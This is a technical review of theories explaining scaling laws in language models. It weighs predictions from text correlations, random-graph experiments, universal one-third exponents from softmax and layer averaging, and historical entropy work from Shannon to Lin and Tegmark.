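For the machine-written TinyStories, the team measured $\beta = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.325$. Ten times as much text extends the horizon by a factor of $10^{1/1.76}$, or about 3.7. This multiplies the excess loss by $3.7^{-0.325}$, or about 0.65. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as much text.

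### The assumption of fast learning

The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its horizon. Detecting that tokens at some distance matter is only the start, and a model may need much more text to learn how to use them. Suppose that, beyond the threshold for each distance, the remaining shortfall shrinks as $D^{-\delta}$. The full result is then

$$a_D = \min\left(\delta,\ \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}\right)$$

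If $\delta$ is the larger of the two, most of the shortfall comes from distances near the horizon, which the model has only begun to use, and the shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the excess loss. If $\delta$ is smaller, poor use of nearby context dominates the loss, and the two text statistics no longer determine the exponent. The team expects this second case for kernel methods, shallow networks and models that count sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length.

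The team checked the assumption for transformers by examining predictions from at most 12 preceding tokens of TinyStories. It used only training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold for each context length. At these sizes the horizon extends past the context, so any further improvement must come from better use of tokens already within the horizon. For every context length, the loss approached its limit with an exponent larger than $\gamma/(2\beta)$.

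This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team subtracted the limiting loss before measuring these exponents, which makes them larger, but didn't subtract a floor when measuring $\gamma$. A fair comparison would use a $\gamma$ fitted to the excess entropy, which would be higher. The within-horizon exponents might still exceed that higher $\gamma$, but the published comparison doesn't show by how much.

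The horizon is not a hard limit for every architecture. On simple artificial grammars, transformers perform as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks can do better because they apply the same operation at every position, so what they learn in one place carries over to others. The team sees this as a sign that some undiscovered architecture or learning algorithm might have a larger exponent on natural language too. The formula would then describe a class of models that includes today's transformers, rather than a limit set by the text alone.

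### Measurements on TinyStories and WikiText

The other dataset was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team tokenized both datasets with a vocabulary of 8,192 and counted token pairs to find $\beta$. The fit used 15 distances from 1 to 200 on TinyStories, since most stories end within 200 tokens, and six distances from 1 to 32 on WikiText.

The team could not estimate $\gamma$ by counting token sequences, because there are about 550 billion possible sequences of even three tokens. They instead estimated it from the losses of trained models. A model's loss with $n$ tokens of context is never below $H_n$ and approaches $H_n as training data increase. The team plotted loss against $n$ for models trained on the largest datasets and fitted the part of the curve that had nearly stopped changing as data increased. This part covered contexts of up to 16 tokens on TinyStories, but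 only the first three points on WikiText.

Most of the models followed GPT-2's design and had about 98 million parameters, with two ways of encoding each token's position. The team also trained versions with up to 600 million parameters for WikiText, and added models based on LLaMA, a more recent transformer design from Meta, for TinyStories. The estimates of $\gamma$ were consistent across designs, which suggests they describe the text rather than one architecture.

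The learning curves came from separate models trained on different amounts of text. For each amount, the team tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes through the data, and checked whether larger models did better. Data should therefore be the only limit on the loss. Unlike the models behind the Chinchilla formula, these models made at least eight passes over their training text.

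| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted $a_D$ | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) |
| Measured $a_D$, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured $a_D$, first 8 dataset sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured $a_D$, first 12 dataset sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | not reported |

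The preprint of February 2026 gave slightly higher values of $\gamma$, 0.34 and 0.27, which would change the predictions to 0.19 and 0.14.

The predicted ranges overlap every measured range, and the team did not choose either statistic to fit the learning curves. But the predicted ranges extend only about one standard error in each direction, while the measured ones are 95% confidence intervals. A 95% interval for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, wide enough to include all the TinyStories measurements as well.

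The measured exponent for TinyStories also falls as the fit includes more dataset sizes. With 12 sizes, its range barely reaches the prediction and overlaps with the range for WikiText. The theory correctly predicts that the loss on TinyStories falls faster over the smaller datasets, but the difference between the two exponents is not much larger than the uncertainty. Two datasets are also too few to show that the formula can rank text collections by how quickly models learn from them.

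### Collapsing the learning curves

A stronger test uses many learning curves at once. For each context length $n$, the team plotted the loss on predictions from exactly $n$ preceding tokens against the amount of training text. These curves differ widely, because a longer context allows a lower final loss but takes more text to exploit. According to the theory, multiplying each loss by $n^\gamma$ and dividing each amount of text by $n^{2\beta}$ should make the curves coincide.

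On TinyStories, for example, the curve for 20 tokens of context should have the same shape as the curve for 10, but lie about 20% lower and take 3.4 times as much text to reach each stage. The GPT-2-style models showed this collapse on both datasets. The collapse is more informative than a single exponent because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ shift the curves in different directions, so an error in one cannot easily offset an error in the other.

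The collapse is a stricter test of $\beta$ than of $\gamma$. Moving $\beta$ outside its error range made the collapse visibly worse. Changing $\gamma$ within its error range made little difference on either dataset, and on WikiText the curves clearly separated only when $\gamma$ was well outside that range.

The LLaMA-style models are an exception, because their curves on TinyStories collapsed best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, far below the 0.88 measured from the text. A $\beta$ of 0.65 would give a predicted data exponent of 0.25, but the overall loss of these models was compatible with the original prediction of 0.185. The two tests therefore support different values of $\beta$ for this design, although in the theory $\beta$ is a property of the text. The team does not explain the discrepancy but suggests that it may come from the limited range of the data or from the architecture.

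### The missing loss floor

In the derivation, $\gamma$ and $a_D$ describe entropy and loss above the loss floor. In the main experiments, the team fitted straight lines to total entropy and total loss on logarithmic axes without subtracting the floor, which makes both exponents too small.

The relation between the exponents can still hold despite this omission. If the loss with $D$ tokens of training text is the total entropy at the horizon, then a 1% increase in $D$ extends the horizon by $1/(2\beta)$ per cent, and the loss falls by that amount times the slope of the entropy curve at the horizon. This reasoning applies to total loss as well as excess loss, provided the slope is measured at distances close to the horizon. The omission therefore does not make the agreement accidental, as it might for a theory that derives an exponent for excess loss from an unrelated statistic.

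But 0.185 is then the local slope of the total loss, and it should shrink as the loss approaches the floor. This would explain the downward drift on TinyStories, though other causes are possible. The 35% reduction in the earlier example is also in total loss, over the range of the experiments. If a third of that loss were irreducible, the loss above the floor would fall with an exponent of about 0.28.

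For the same reason, the predictions do not conflict with the refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.37, which describes excess loss on different text. Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095 is a closer comparison because their fit also had no floor. Predicting the exponent of the excess loss would require estimating $H_\infty$ first, and the contexts in the experiments are too short to estimate it well.

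### How much one could know before training

Counting token pairs requires no trained model, but $\beta$ depends on how the text is tokenized, as Cagnetta and Wyart point out, so it is a property of the text and the tokenizer together.

The entropy exponent $\gamma$ is harder to obtain in advance. The team measured it from the model trained on the largest dataset, which is the end of the learning curve that the formula is meant to predict. The prediction is not circular, because $\gamma$ comes from comparing context lengths at one dataset size, while $a_D$ comes from comparing dataset sizes, and the two slopes could have been unrelated. But anyone following this procedure would have to train a model on the largest dataset before making the forecast.

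Estimating $\gamma$ may be possible with less compute. The losses for short contexts settle early, so a model trained on part of the data might give nearly the same $\gamma$. An existing language model could also estimate the entropies of a new text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theory of text generated by random grammars, uses the losses of existing language models to approximate conditional entropy. Combining such an estimate with pair counts would allow a real forecast of how models will improve on a given text, which the team's published tests do not include.

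The choice of fitting range is another problem for forecasting. The formula has no constants to adjust, but someone has to decide which part of each curve to treat as the power law. In WikiText, the correlations follow a broken power law, with one slope at short distances and another at longer ones. The team used the first slope because it covers the horizons its models could reach. In both datasets, it also ignored a small peak in the correlations at a distance of about 10 tokens. These choices are sensible, but a forecaster would have to make them without seeing the learning curves.

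### Longer contexts

The largest training sets gave horizons of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. That range covers much of grammar, but not the plot of a novel or the structure of a computer program. Leading models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more, but if the first slope in WikiText continued, a thousand times as much text would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 1,200.

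The slope of WikiText's correlations changes at longer distances, which suggests a demanding test. The formula uses the $\beta$ that applies at the current horizon, so the learning curve should bend once the horizon passes this break, at a dataset size that one could estimate from pair counts. A steeper fall in correlations would slow the growth of the horizon and lower the exponent, and a gentler fall would raise it. A correctly predicted bend would be much harder to explain by coincidence than a match between two exponents near 0.15.

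The power law for entropy may also fail at longer distances. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* derives such a law from a reader's uncertainty about the grammar, which shrinks as the reader sees more of the text. Its curves fit most measurements of real text very well, but for the Qwen and Llama models, uncertainty at first falls faster than a power law and keeps falling at the longest contexts, where the theory predicts it should be levelling off. For Wikipedia, the curve bends more sharply than predicted. If entropy falls unusually fast over short contexts in WikiText and TinyStories too, a $\gamma$ fitted to the first few tokens will be too high for longer horizons.

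### The prediction from intrinsic dimension

For TinyStories, the theory of intrinsic dimension predicts a smaller exponent than the 0.185 implied by the correlation and entropy exponents. Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent below 0.15, and their prediction from the dimension was within 0.02 of that, so it was at most about 0.17. Their formula, $2/(2+d)$, would give 0.185 only if the intrinsic dimension $d$ were about 8.8.

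This comparison does not show which theory is better, because the two teams measured different learning curves for the same stories, and each prediction agrees better with its own team's measurements. The models were of similar size, but the teams trained them differently. The slope of a curve fitted without a floor also depends on how much text the experiments covered. Deciding between the theories would require testing both predictions on one set of learning curves, with the same tokens and the same treatment of the floor.

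The order of the datasets doesn't separate the theories either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* estimates a lower dimension for TinyStories than for WikiText, so the dimension theory also predicts a larger exponent for TinyStories. The paper tested its predictions with only 50,000 to 800,000 training tokens and describes the measured and predicted exponents as comparable in magnitude, which is too loose a match to distinguish the theories.

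The text-statistics theory takes one of its inputs from the text alone and requires no assumption about smoothness. It also predicts how the learning curve changes with context length, which can't be inferred from a single dimension.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments since the preprint came out in February 2026. Even if the results hold up, correlations that fade as a power law cannot be the only source of scaling laws, because Barkeshli and colleagues obtained scaling laws from random walks whose correlations follow no power law.

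## Scaling laws from data that contain no power laws

Most theories trace scaling exponents to a power law in the data, whether in a spectrum, the frequencies of words or skills, or correlations. But Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws in transformers trained on sequences without such a power law, which suggests that transformers don't need one. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and their group at MIT go further and argue that the exponents of language models are fixed and hardly depend on the data.

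### Random walks on a random graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of the pairs. Barkeshli and colleagues used a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 randomly placed edges. At each step, a random walk on this graph moves to any of the current node's neighbours with equal probability. Each node counts as a token, so a walk is a text in which the next token depends only on the current one. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node.

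This graph contains no power law that could produce one in the loss. Nodes have 13 neighbours on average, and because the edges are random, few have many more or many fewer. The walk visits nodes in proportion to their number of neighbours, so all tokens are about equally common, unlike words in natural language. The eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix follow a semicircle distribution, not a power law. Correlations along the walk decay exponentially with distance.

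The excess loss still fell as a power law in both model size and data, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results better than exponential curves did, with squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

So transformers can have scaling laws without power laws in the data. But the exponents were not the same for every graph.

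| Graph | Power law in the graph | $a_N$ | $a_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | no | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges | no | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 8,192 nodes, 49,131 edges | yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | no | 2.44 | 1.36 |

In the third graph, the number of neighbours follows a power law, so a few nodes have very many. This power law barely changed the data exponent, but using a larger graph changed both exponents greatly. The exact values deserve some caution because the random-graph results depended on careful tuning of the training settings.

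### Whether a finite table is a fair model of language

To predict a random walk, a model only has to learn the probability of moving from each node to each other node. The obvious method is to count how often each move occurs. If a node has $k$ neighbours and appears $n$ times in the training data, the expected excess loss at that node is about $(k-1)/(2n)$. The average over the 8,192-node graph is about $49{,}000/D$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, or 0.005 after 10 million tokens. Counting therefore has a data exponent of 1, as in the variance-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues.

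Counting eventually improves faster with more text than the transformers did. Halving its excess loss then takes twice as much text, compared with 2.5 times as much at the transformers' exponent of 0.75. Since the same sequences allow a larger exponent, the value of 0.75 must come partly from how transformers learn.

The parameter exponent may also reflect how well the models trained more than how much they could store. The models used at least 128 numbers to represent each node, so even the smallest model for this graph had over a million parameters. That is about ten times the number of possible moves, so the model probably had room for the whole table. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that small models often fall short because training does not find a good solution, even though one exists. They add that perfect optimisation at each size might remove the power law in model size.

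A finite table describes the earliest stage of language learning reasonably well, when a model learns which tokens tend to follow which, but it describes later stages poorly. In 10 billion tokens of web text, Barkeshli and colleagues found about 130 million distinct pairs of adjacent tokens, most of which appeared only a few times. There are too many possible longer contexts for any text collection to cover. The exponent of 1 appears only after each entry of the table has occurred several times in the training data, which never happens for long contexts. A model of a random walk only has to recognise the current node, but a language model has to generalise to passages that were not in its training data.

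The random walks are therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that scaling laws require power laws in the data, but they are little help in predicting the exponents for language.

### From token pairs to real text

To connect the two settings, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on four kinds of text derived from FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. In order of increasing complexity, these were a random walk that used the frequencies of token pairs in the pages, text generated by a one-layer transformer trained on the pages, text generated by a two-layer transformer trained the same way, and the pages themselves.

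| Training text | Estimated loss floor | $a_N$ | $a_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent falls by half, and almost all of the drop comes when the text first depends on more than one earlier token. The exponent does not fall further between text from the two-layer transformer and real text. The data exponent stays near 0.5, and its decline from 0.55 to 0.41 is not much larger than the variation between model sizes.

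This sequence varies the complexity of the text but not whether it contains power laws. The frequencies of token pairs already roughly follow a power law, yet the parameter exponent for token pairs is 0.98, close to the 1.03 for the random graph, which contains no power laws.

The exponents also depend on the training method. The results in the table used maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width. With the standard rule, a context of 100 tokens instead of 50, and larger batches, two-layer transformers had a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.51 on the same web pages. The parameter exponent changed by 0.15, which is three times the difference between real text and text from a one-layer transformer. The new value of 0.35 equals the refitted Chinchilla exponent, although models this shallow with so short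 a context cannot use most of the structure in a document.

### One third from softmax

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exponent for training time from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so a token whose score is 7 higher than another's is about 1,100 times as probable. A model therefore needs large differences between its scores to produce a peaked distribution, in which one or a few options have most of the probability.

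Suppose a model already ranks the options correctly, but its scores are too close together. Let $\beta$ be the spread of its scores and $\beta^*$ the spread it needs. Once $\beta$ is large, the model is nearly certain wherever one option is far ahead. The remaining loss comes from inputs where the best option's lead is still too small, and the share of such inputs is proportional to $1/\beta$. The loss is therefore proportional to $1/\beta$, and its slope to $1/\beta^2$. Gradient descent changes $\beta$ at a rate proportional to this slope:

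$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so } \beta \propto \tau^{1/3} \text{ and excess loss} \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

Here $\tau$ is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. As the model becomes more confident, the gradient shrinks, so halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. Developers usually train on fresh text at each step, so $\tau$ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and the data exponent is also one third.

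The derivation requires peaked distributions but no power law in the data. In experiments with small networks, Liu and colleagues found the same exponent when they gave the data a power-law structure, added layers, or trained on MNIST.

The law holds only while $\beta$ is large but still far below $\beta^*$, and this range may be narrow for language. The team estimates that the law begins at a $\beta$ of about 4.55 and that the entropy of text implies a $\beta^*$ of at least 6.87. If $\beta^*$ were 6.87, $\beta$ would reach it after training time grew by a factor of only 3.4, too short a range for a scaling law. Tokens that are much more predictable than average would give a longer range. But in the Pythia models, the spread of the output scores stopped growing while the loss continued to fall. The team attributes the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, which its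 derivation doesn't cover.

The group later moved its explanation to attention heads, which use softmax to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) showed in small models that any softmax with a peaked target can slow training in this way, wherever it sits in the network. In the largest Pythia model, the scores in some attention heads kept growing with an exponent near one third, while the output scores did not. The group also trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. The last part of its loss curve still had an exponent of about one third.

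This experiment is good evidence that the output softmax is not the only cause. The explanation therefore changed while the predicted exponent stayed the same, so an observed exponent near one third does not by itself confirm either explanation.

### Width and depth

The width $m$ of a transformer is the number of dimensions in which it represents each token. Models represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' vectors therefore overlap, and each feature interferes slightly with the others. If 50,000 vectors spread out evenly in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/1,000. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that this interference makes the excess loss proportional to $1/m$, so doubling the width halves it.

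They tested the idea with a small network that compresses and reconstructs artificial data, in which the frequency of the $k$th feature falls as $k^{-(a+1)}$. With little superposition, the network represents only the most common features and ignores the rest. The exponent for width is then $a$, the same as the quanta model's exponent for parameters. With strong superposition, the network represents all the features with some overlap, and the exponent follows a different rule:

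$$\max(1,\ 2a)$$

The exponent is therefore independent of the data only if $a$ is below 0.5. Token frequencies in real text meet this condition because their $a$ is near zero, but nobody knows whether tokens are the right features to count. Liu and colleagues fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of public language models.

A transformer of depth $\ell$ has $\ell$ layers, each of which adds a correction to the representation it receives. If all the layers estimate the same overall change and make independent errors, averaging makes the error proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as $1/\ell$. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two other possibilities. If the layers followed a smooth path in small steps, the loss would fall as $1/\ell^3$ after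 full training. If each layer added a new level of abstraction, the exponent would depend on the structure of the data.

In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers changed 99.6% of tokens by small and similar amounts, and the changes in neighbouring layers were only weakly related. This pattern fits averaging better than a smooth path or a hierarchy with one level per layer. Liu and colleagues cannot rule out other mechanisms, and they acknowledge that groups of layers may have different functions.

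They also do not explain why the layers are so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) takes up this question. It notes that in models with linear attention, which has no softmax, a power law in depth depends on a power law in the data's spectrum. If real transformers show a power law in depth without one in the data, the nonlinearity of attention is a likely reason.

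### One third for model size and one sixth for compute

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the three results into one formula:

$$L = E + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

The constants $c_D$, $c_m$ and $c_\ell$ are coefficients. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. If a developer keeps this number fixed and increases the width by 1%, the depth must fall by about 2%. The width term then falls by 1% and the depth term rises by 2%. The best shape is the one at which these changes cancel, so the width term must be twice the depth term:

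$$\frac{c_m}{m} = \frac{2c_\ell}{\ell}, \qquad \text{or } \frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, each as $N^{1/3}$. Both terms then shrink as $N^{-1/3}$, so the parameter exponent is one third. Doubling both width and depth multiplies the number of parameters by eight and halves this part of the loss.

Compute is about $6ND$. The terms $c_N/N^{1/3}$ and $c_D/D^{1/3}$ have the same exponent, so for fixed compute their sum is smallest when they are equal. $N$ and $D$ then both grow as the square root of compute, and the excess loss falls as compute to the power $-1/6$. Halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute, compared with about 49 times under the refitted Chinchilla formula.

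### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore mostly fitted the coefficients with the exponents held at their predicted values. They also let the exponents vary, with these results.

| Models | Exponent for | Predicted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | training tokens | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
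| Farseer | parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | training tokens | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Width is always proportional to depth in the Farseer family of models, so these models can't be used to separate the effects of the two. Coming this close to six measurements without fitting any exponents to them is impressive. No theory that starts from the statistics of data has done as well on large language models.

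The test is less strict than the table suggests, because Liu and Gore left out runs that they considered insufficiently trained. They dropped the 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest losses. They chose how many to drop by minimising the uncertainty of a fit with the exponents already fixed at the predicted values. Runs that disagree with those values increase this uncertainty, so the procedure tends to remove them. The same group's study of depth used about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and found a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 instead of 0.34, so the choice of runs can change the exponent by more than its stated error. Even after the exclusions, Farseer's parameter exponent is about three standard errors below one third.

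Agreement between these families also cannot show that the data are irrelevant. All the Pythia models were trained on The Pile, so comparing them tests whether the exponent depends on model size, not whether it depends on the text. The three families were trained on different collections, but these were all broad mixtures and may have similar statistics. A data-based theory would then also predict similar exponents.

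If the exponents are fixed, a developer knows how steep the loss curve will be without measuring anything, and the data change only its height. That change can still be large. With an exponent of one third, data that halved the coefficient $c_D$ would let a model reach the same loss with an eighth of the text. The coefficients also determine the best number of training tokens per parameter, which is $(c_D/c_N)^3$. Because of the cube, small errors in the coefficients change this ratio a lot. Fitting width and depth separately to the Chinchilla runs gives a ratio of about 36, while fitting the number of parameters directly to the same runs gives about 24. Liu and Gore call for research on how data affect the coefficients, which neither their theory nor data-based theories can yet predict.

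### When the data can still set the exponent

In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) solved a model in which both explanations can be right. The model is a one-layer network that learns to sort random inputs into classes. Late in training, only inputs very close to the boundary between two classes still affect the weights. As the network's scores grow, this zone thins, and both the loss and the share of wrong answers fall with an exponent of one third. Giving the inputs a power-law spectrum lengthened the early phase but did not visibly change the later slope.

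The result changes if the task consists of many subtasks whose frequencies fall as $k^{-(a+1)}$. The share of wrong answers then falls with the exponent

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{3},\ \frac{a}{a+1}\right)$$

The second expression is the data exponent in the theories of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues. The model's scaling exponent cannot exceed one third. For $a = 1$ the second expression would be 0.5, so the limit of one third applies. For $a = 0.35$ it is 0.26, so the data set the scaling exponent. This happens whenever $a$ is below 0.5, because the network then encounters rare subtasks so late that they dominate the remaining errors.

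If the excess loss is a sum of power laws, the part that falls most slowly eventually dominates. This is a problem for how Liu and Gore propose to reconcile their theory with the data-based ones. They suggest that the data determine the exponent early in training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the universal value of one third takes over once the predictions become peaked. They cite the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 predicted from text statistics as an example of early behaviour. But a part of the loss that fell this slowly would dominate late in training, not early, unless the model had finished learning that part by then.

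Part of the gap may also arise because the text-statistics theory's fits include the loss floor, as the group's paper on attention notes. Subtracting the floor would bring the values closer together even without two phases of training.

Another difference is what limits the loss. The softmax theory describes how long a model must train when it always has fresh text. Liu and Gore conclude that training steps are the real limit in large-scale training, and that developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing text. But the TinyStories and WikiText experiments did reuse text, and the loss was limited by the amount of text and still fell as a power of that amount. A theory of slow training cannot explain this curve, though it may explain what happens when developers use each text only once.

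### An experiment that could decide

The clearest test would be to train one architecture at large scale, with the same training method, on several text collections whose statistics predict different exponents. If the exponents do not depend on the data, log-log plots of excess loss will be parallel lines at different heights. If the data determine the exponents, the slopes will differ in the predicted order.

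With 100 times as much text, an exponent of one third would reduce the loss above the floor to 22% of its starting value, and an exponent of one quarter would reduce it to 32%. A wrong estimate of the floor could hide this difference. Artificial languages avoid the problem because researchers can calculate the floor from the rules. The grammar with 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol would not help, since its predicted data exponent is also one third, but other grammars have different predicted exponents.

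The experiments that run from token pairs to real text are a small version of this test, because they change the text while keeping the architecture and training method the same. The results partly support each side. The data exponent changed little, as the fixed-exponent theory predicts, although most of its values were well above one third. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. These models all have two layers, so only their width varies, and many of their parameters are in the token embedding table. If the excess loss were proportional to $1/m$, the parameter exponent would be about 0.8 for every kind of text. Token pairs gave a somewhat higher value, and real text gave 0.50 with one training method and 0.35 with the other. Liu and Gore could reply that their formula applies only to large, well-trained models, so the same comparison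 at a larger scale would be more informative.

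## Could the theories have predicted the success of language modelling?

Most theories of how language models scale appeared after experimenters had measured the exponents. A harder test is what someone could have forecast before May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter model was trained only to predict the next token of internet text, yet it could translate, do arithmetic and write simple programs when given a few examples in its prompt. The evidence available by then supported a forecast that the loss on text would fall as a power law, and it gave a rough range for the loss floor. But it was a poor basis for predicting the exponent and almost no basis for predicting what the models would be able to do.

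### Shannon's readers and Hilberg's straight line

In 1951 Claude Shannon measured how well people predict English. He showed readers part of a text, asked them to guess the next letter, and counted the guesses they needed. As Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby explain in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, the entropy of these counts is an upper limit on the uncertainty about the next letter. Shannon varied the length of the visible text up to about 100 letters, which showed how much extra context helped.

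Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. This was in effect a forecast of the lowest loss a language model could reach, and it has held up well. The 2026 estimate from public language models is 0.59 bits per byte, and a byte of English text is usually one character. The match with the bottom of Shannon's range is partly luck, because he used different text and a simpler alphabet.

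In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic axes. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) recounts that about a dozen points lay close to a straight line, which led Hilberg to conjecture that the entropy of a passage grows as the square root of its length. Taken literally, this means a reader with enough context could predict text almost perfectly. Researchers now usually add a term for the loss floor to Hilberg's hypothesis.

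*Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) calls Hilberg's evidence meagre. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* says that Shannon himself was not convinced of any particular law. It adds that readers' guesses may be misleading if their sense of the language differs from the statistics of the text.

Better evidence came in 1994, when Ebeling and Pöschel counted letter sequences in long texts such as *Moby Dick* and found the same slow approach to the floor. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) uses compression programs to compare natural language with simple sources that have a fixed number of parameters. For those sources, the information that two neighbouring blocks share should grow only as the logarithm of their length. Estimates from the common Lempel–Ziv method grew roughly as a power law for both, so they could not support Hilberg's claim. A more sensitive method gave a power law for language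 and logarithmic growth for the simple sources.

### From predictive information to a learning curve

In 2001 Bialek and colleagues connected such measurements to learning. They wrote the entropy of $N$ symbols as

$$S(N) = S_0 N + S_1(N)$$

This is the same split as in Hilberg's hypothesis, with $S_0$ as the floor, except that $S_1$ need not be a power law. The information that a past of $N$ symbols gives about a future of $M$ symbols is $S(N) + S(M) - S(N+M)$. The $S_0$ terms cancel, and for a very long future the result is $S_1(N)$, which they called the predictive information.

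They illustrated it with three sequences of a billion binary digits, generated by rules that make digits depend on one another. In the first, each digit depended only on its neighbours, with a strength that never changed. $S_1$ was constant, because only the last digit helped to predict the next. In the second, the strength changed every 400,000 digits, so an observer could gradually estimate its current value, and $S_1$ grew as a logarithm. In the third, distant digits also influenced one another, so there were many strengths to learn. $S_1$ grew as a power law, because a longer sample kept revealing weaker influences.

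The learning curve follows in two steps. An ideal predictor that has seen $N$ symbols has an expected penalty of $S(N+1) - S(N)$ on the next one. Subtracting the floor $S_0$ gives its excess loss:

$$\Lambda(N) = S_1(N+1) - S_1(N) \approx \frac{dS_1}{dN}$$

If the source has $K$ unknown parameters, $S_1$ is about $\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$. If $S_1$ grows as a power law, it is $A N^\nu$ with $\nu$ between 0 and 1. The two learning curves are then

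$$\Lambda(N) \approx \frac{K}{2\ln 2}\,\frac{1}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda(N) \approx \nu A\, N^{-(1-\nu)}$$

A source with finitely many parameters therefore has an exponent of 1, and a richer source has a smaller one. Hilberg's square root gives $\nu = 1/2$, so the exponent is 0.5 and four times as much text halves the excess loss.

Bialek and colleagues thought that language probably belonged with the richer sources. Their shorter paper, *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, attributes this to the new kinds of regularity that appear as a text gets longer. Spelling helps a reader predict the rest of a long word, grammar connects the words, and the unity of a book lets a reader guess the subject of the last page from the first few pages.

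### Whether one could have foreseen a power law

Someone who read this work in 2001 could reasonably have expected the excess loss on text to fall as a power law. But the argument concerned an ideal predictor. It did not show that a neural network could come close to one, and it gave no formula for the effect of model size.

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) gave another reason to expect older language models to fall short. Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between two characters, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. In English and French text, it fell roughly as a power of the distance between the characters. They proved that in a Markov model, where the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, mutual information that falls to zero must eventually do so exponentially. Adding more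 memory is impractical, because even with only four symbols, a model with a memory of 1,000 symbols would need about $10^{602}$ parameters. Grammars that build sentences from nested parts can produce the power law. Recurrent neural networks can imitate it, though Lin and Tegmark noted that they could still underestimate long-range information.

They found that mutual information also fell roughly as a power law outside language, in a Bach partita and in human chromosome 5. The long-range information in their Wikipedia sample seemed to come mostly from formatting code. A forecaster who relied on this statistic would have had as much reason to expect general abilities from a model of DNA as from a model of English.

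Such a power law is also not necessary for smooth scaling. Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on text and video falls as a power law, plus a constant, with position in the sequence. The loss on images does not follow this pattern and is highest for the first pixels and near the centre, but it still falls as a power law with model size. A forecast based on long-range correlations would therefore have been right for text but could have been wrong for images.

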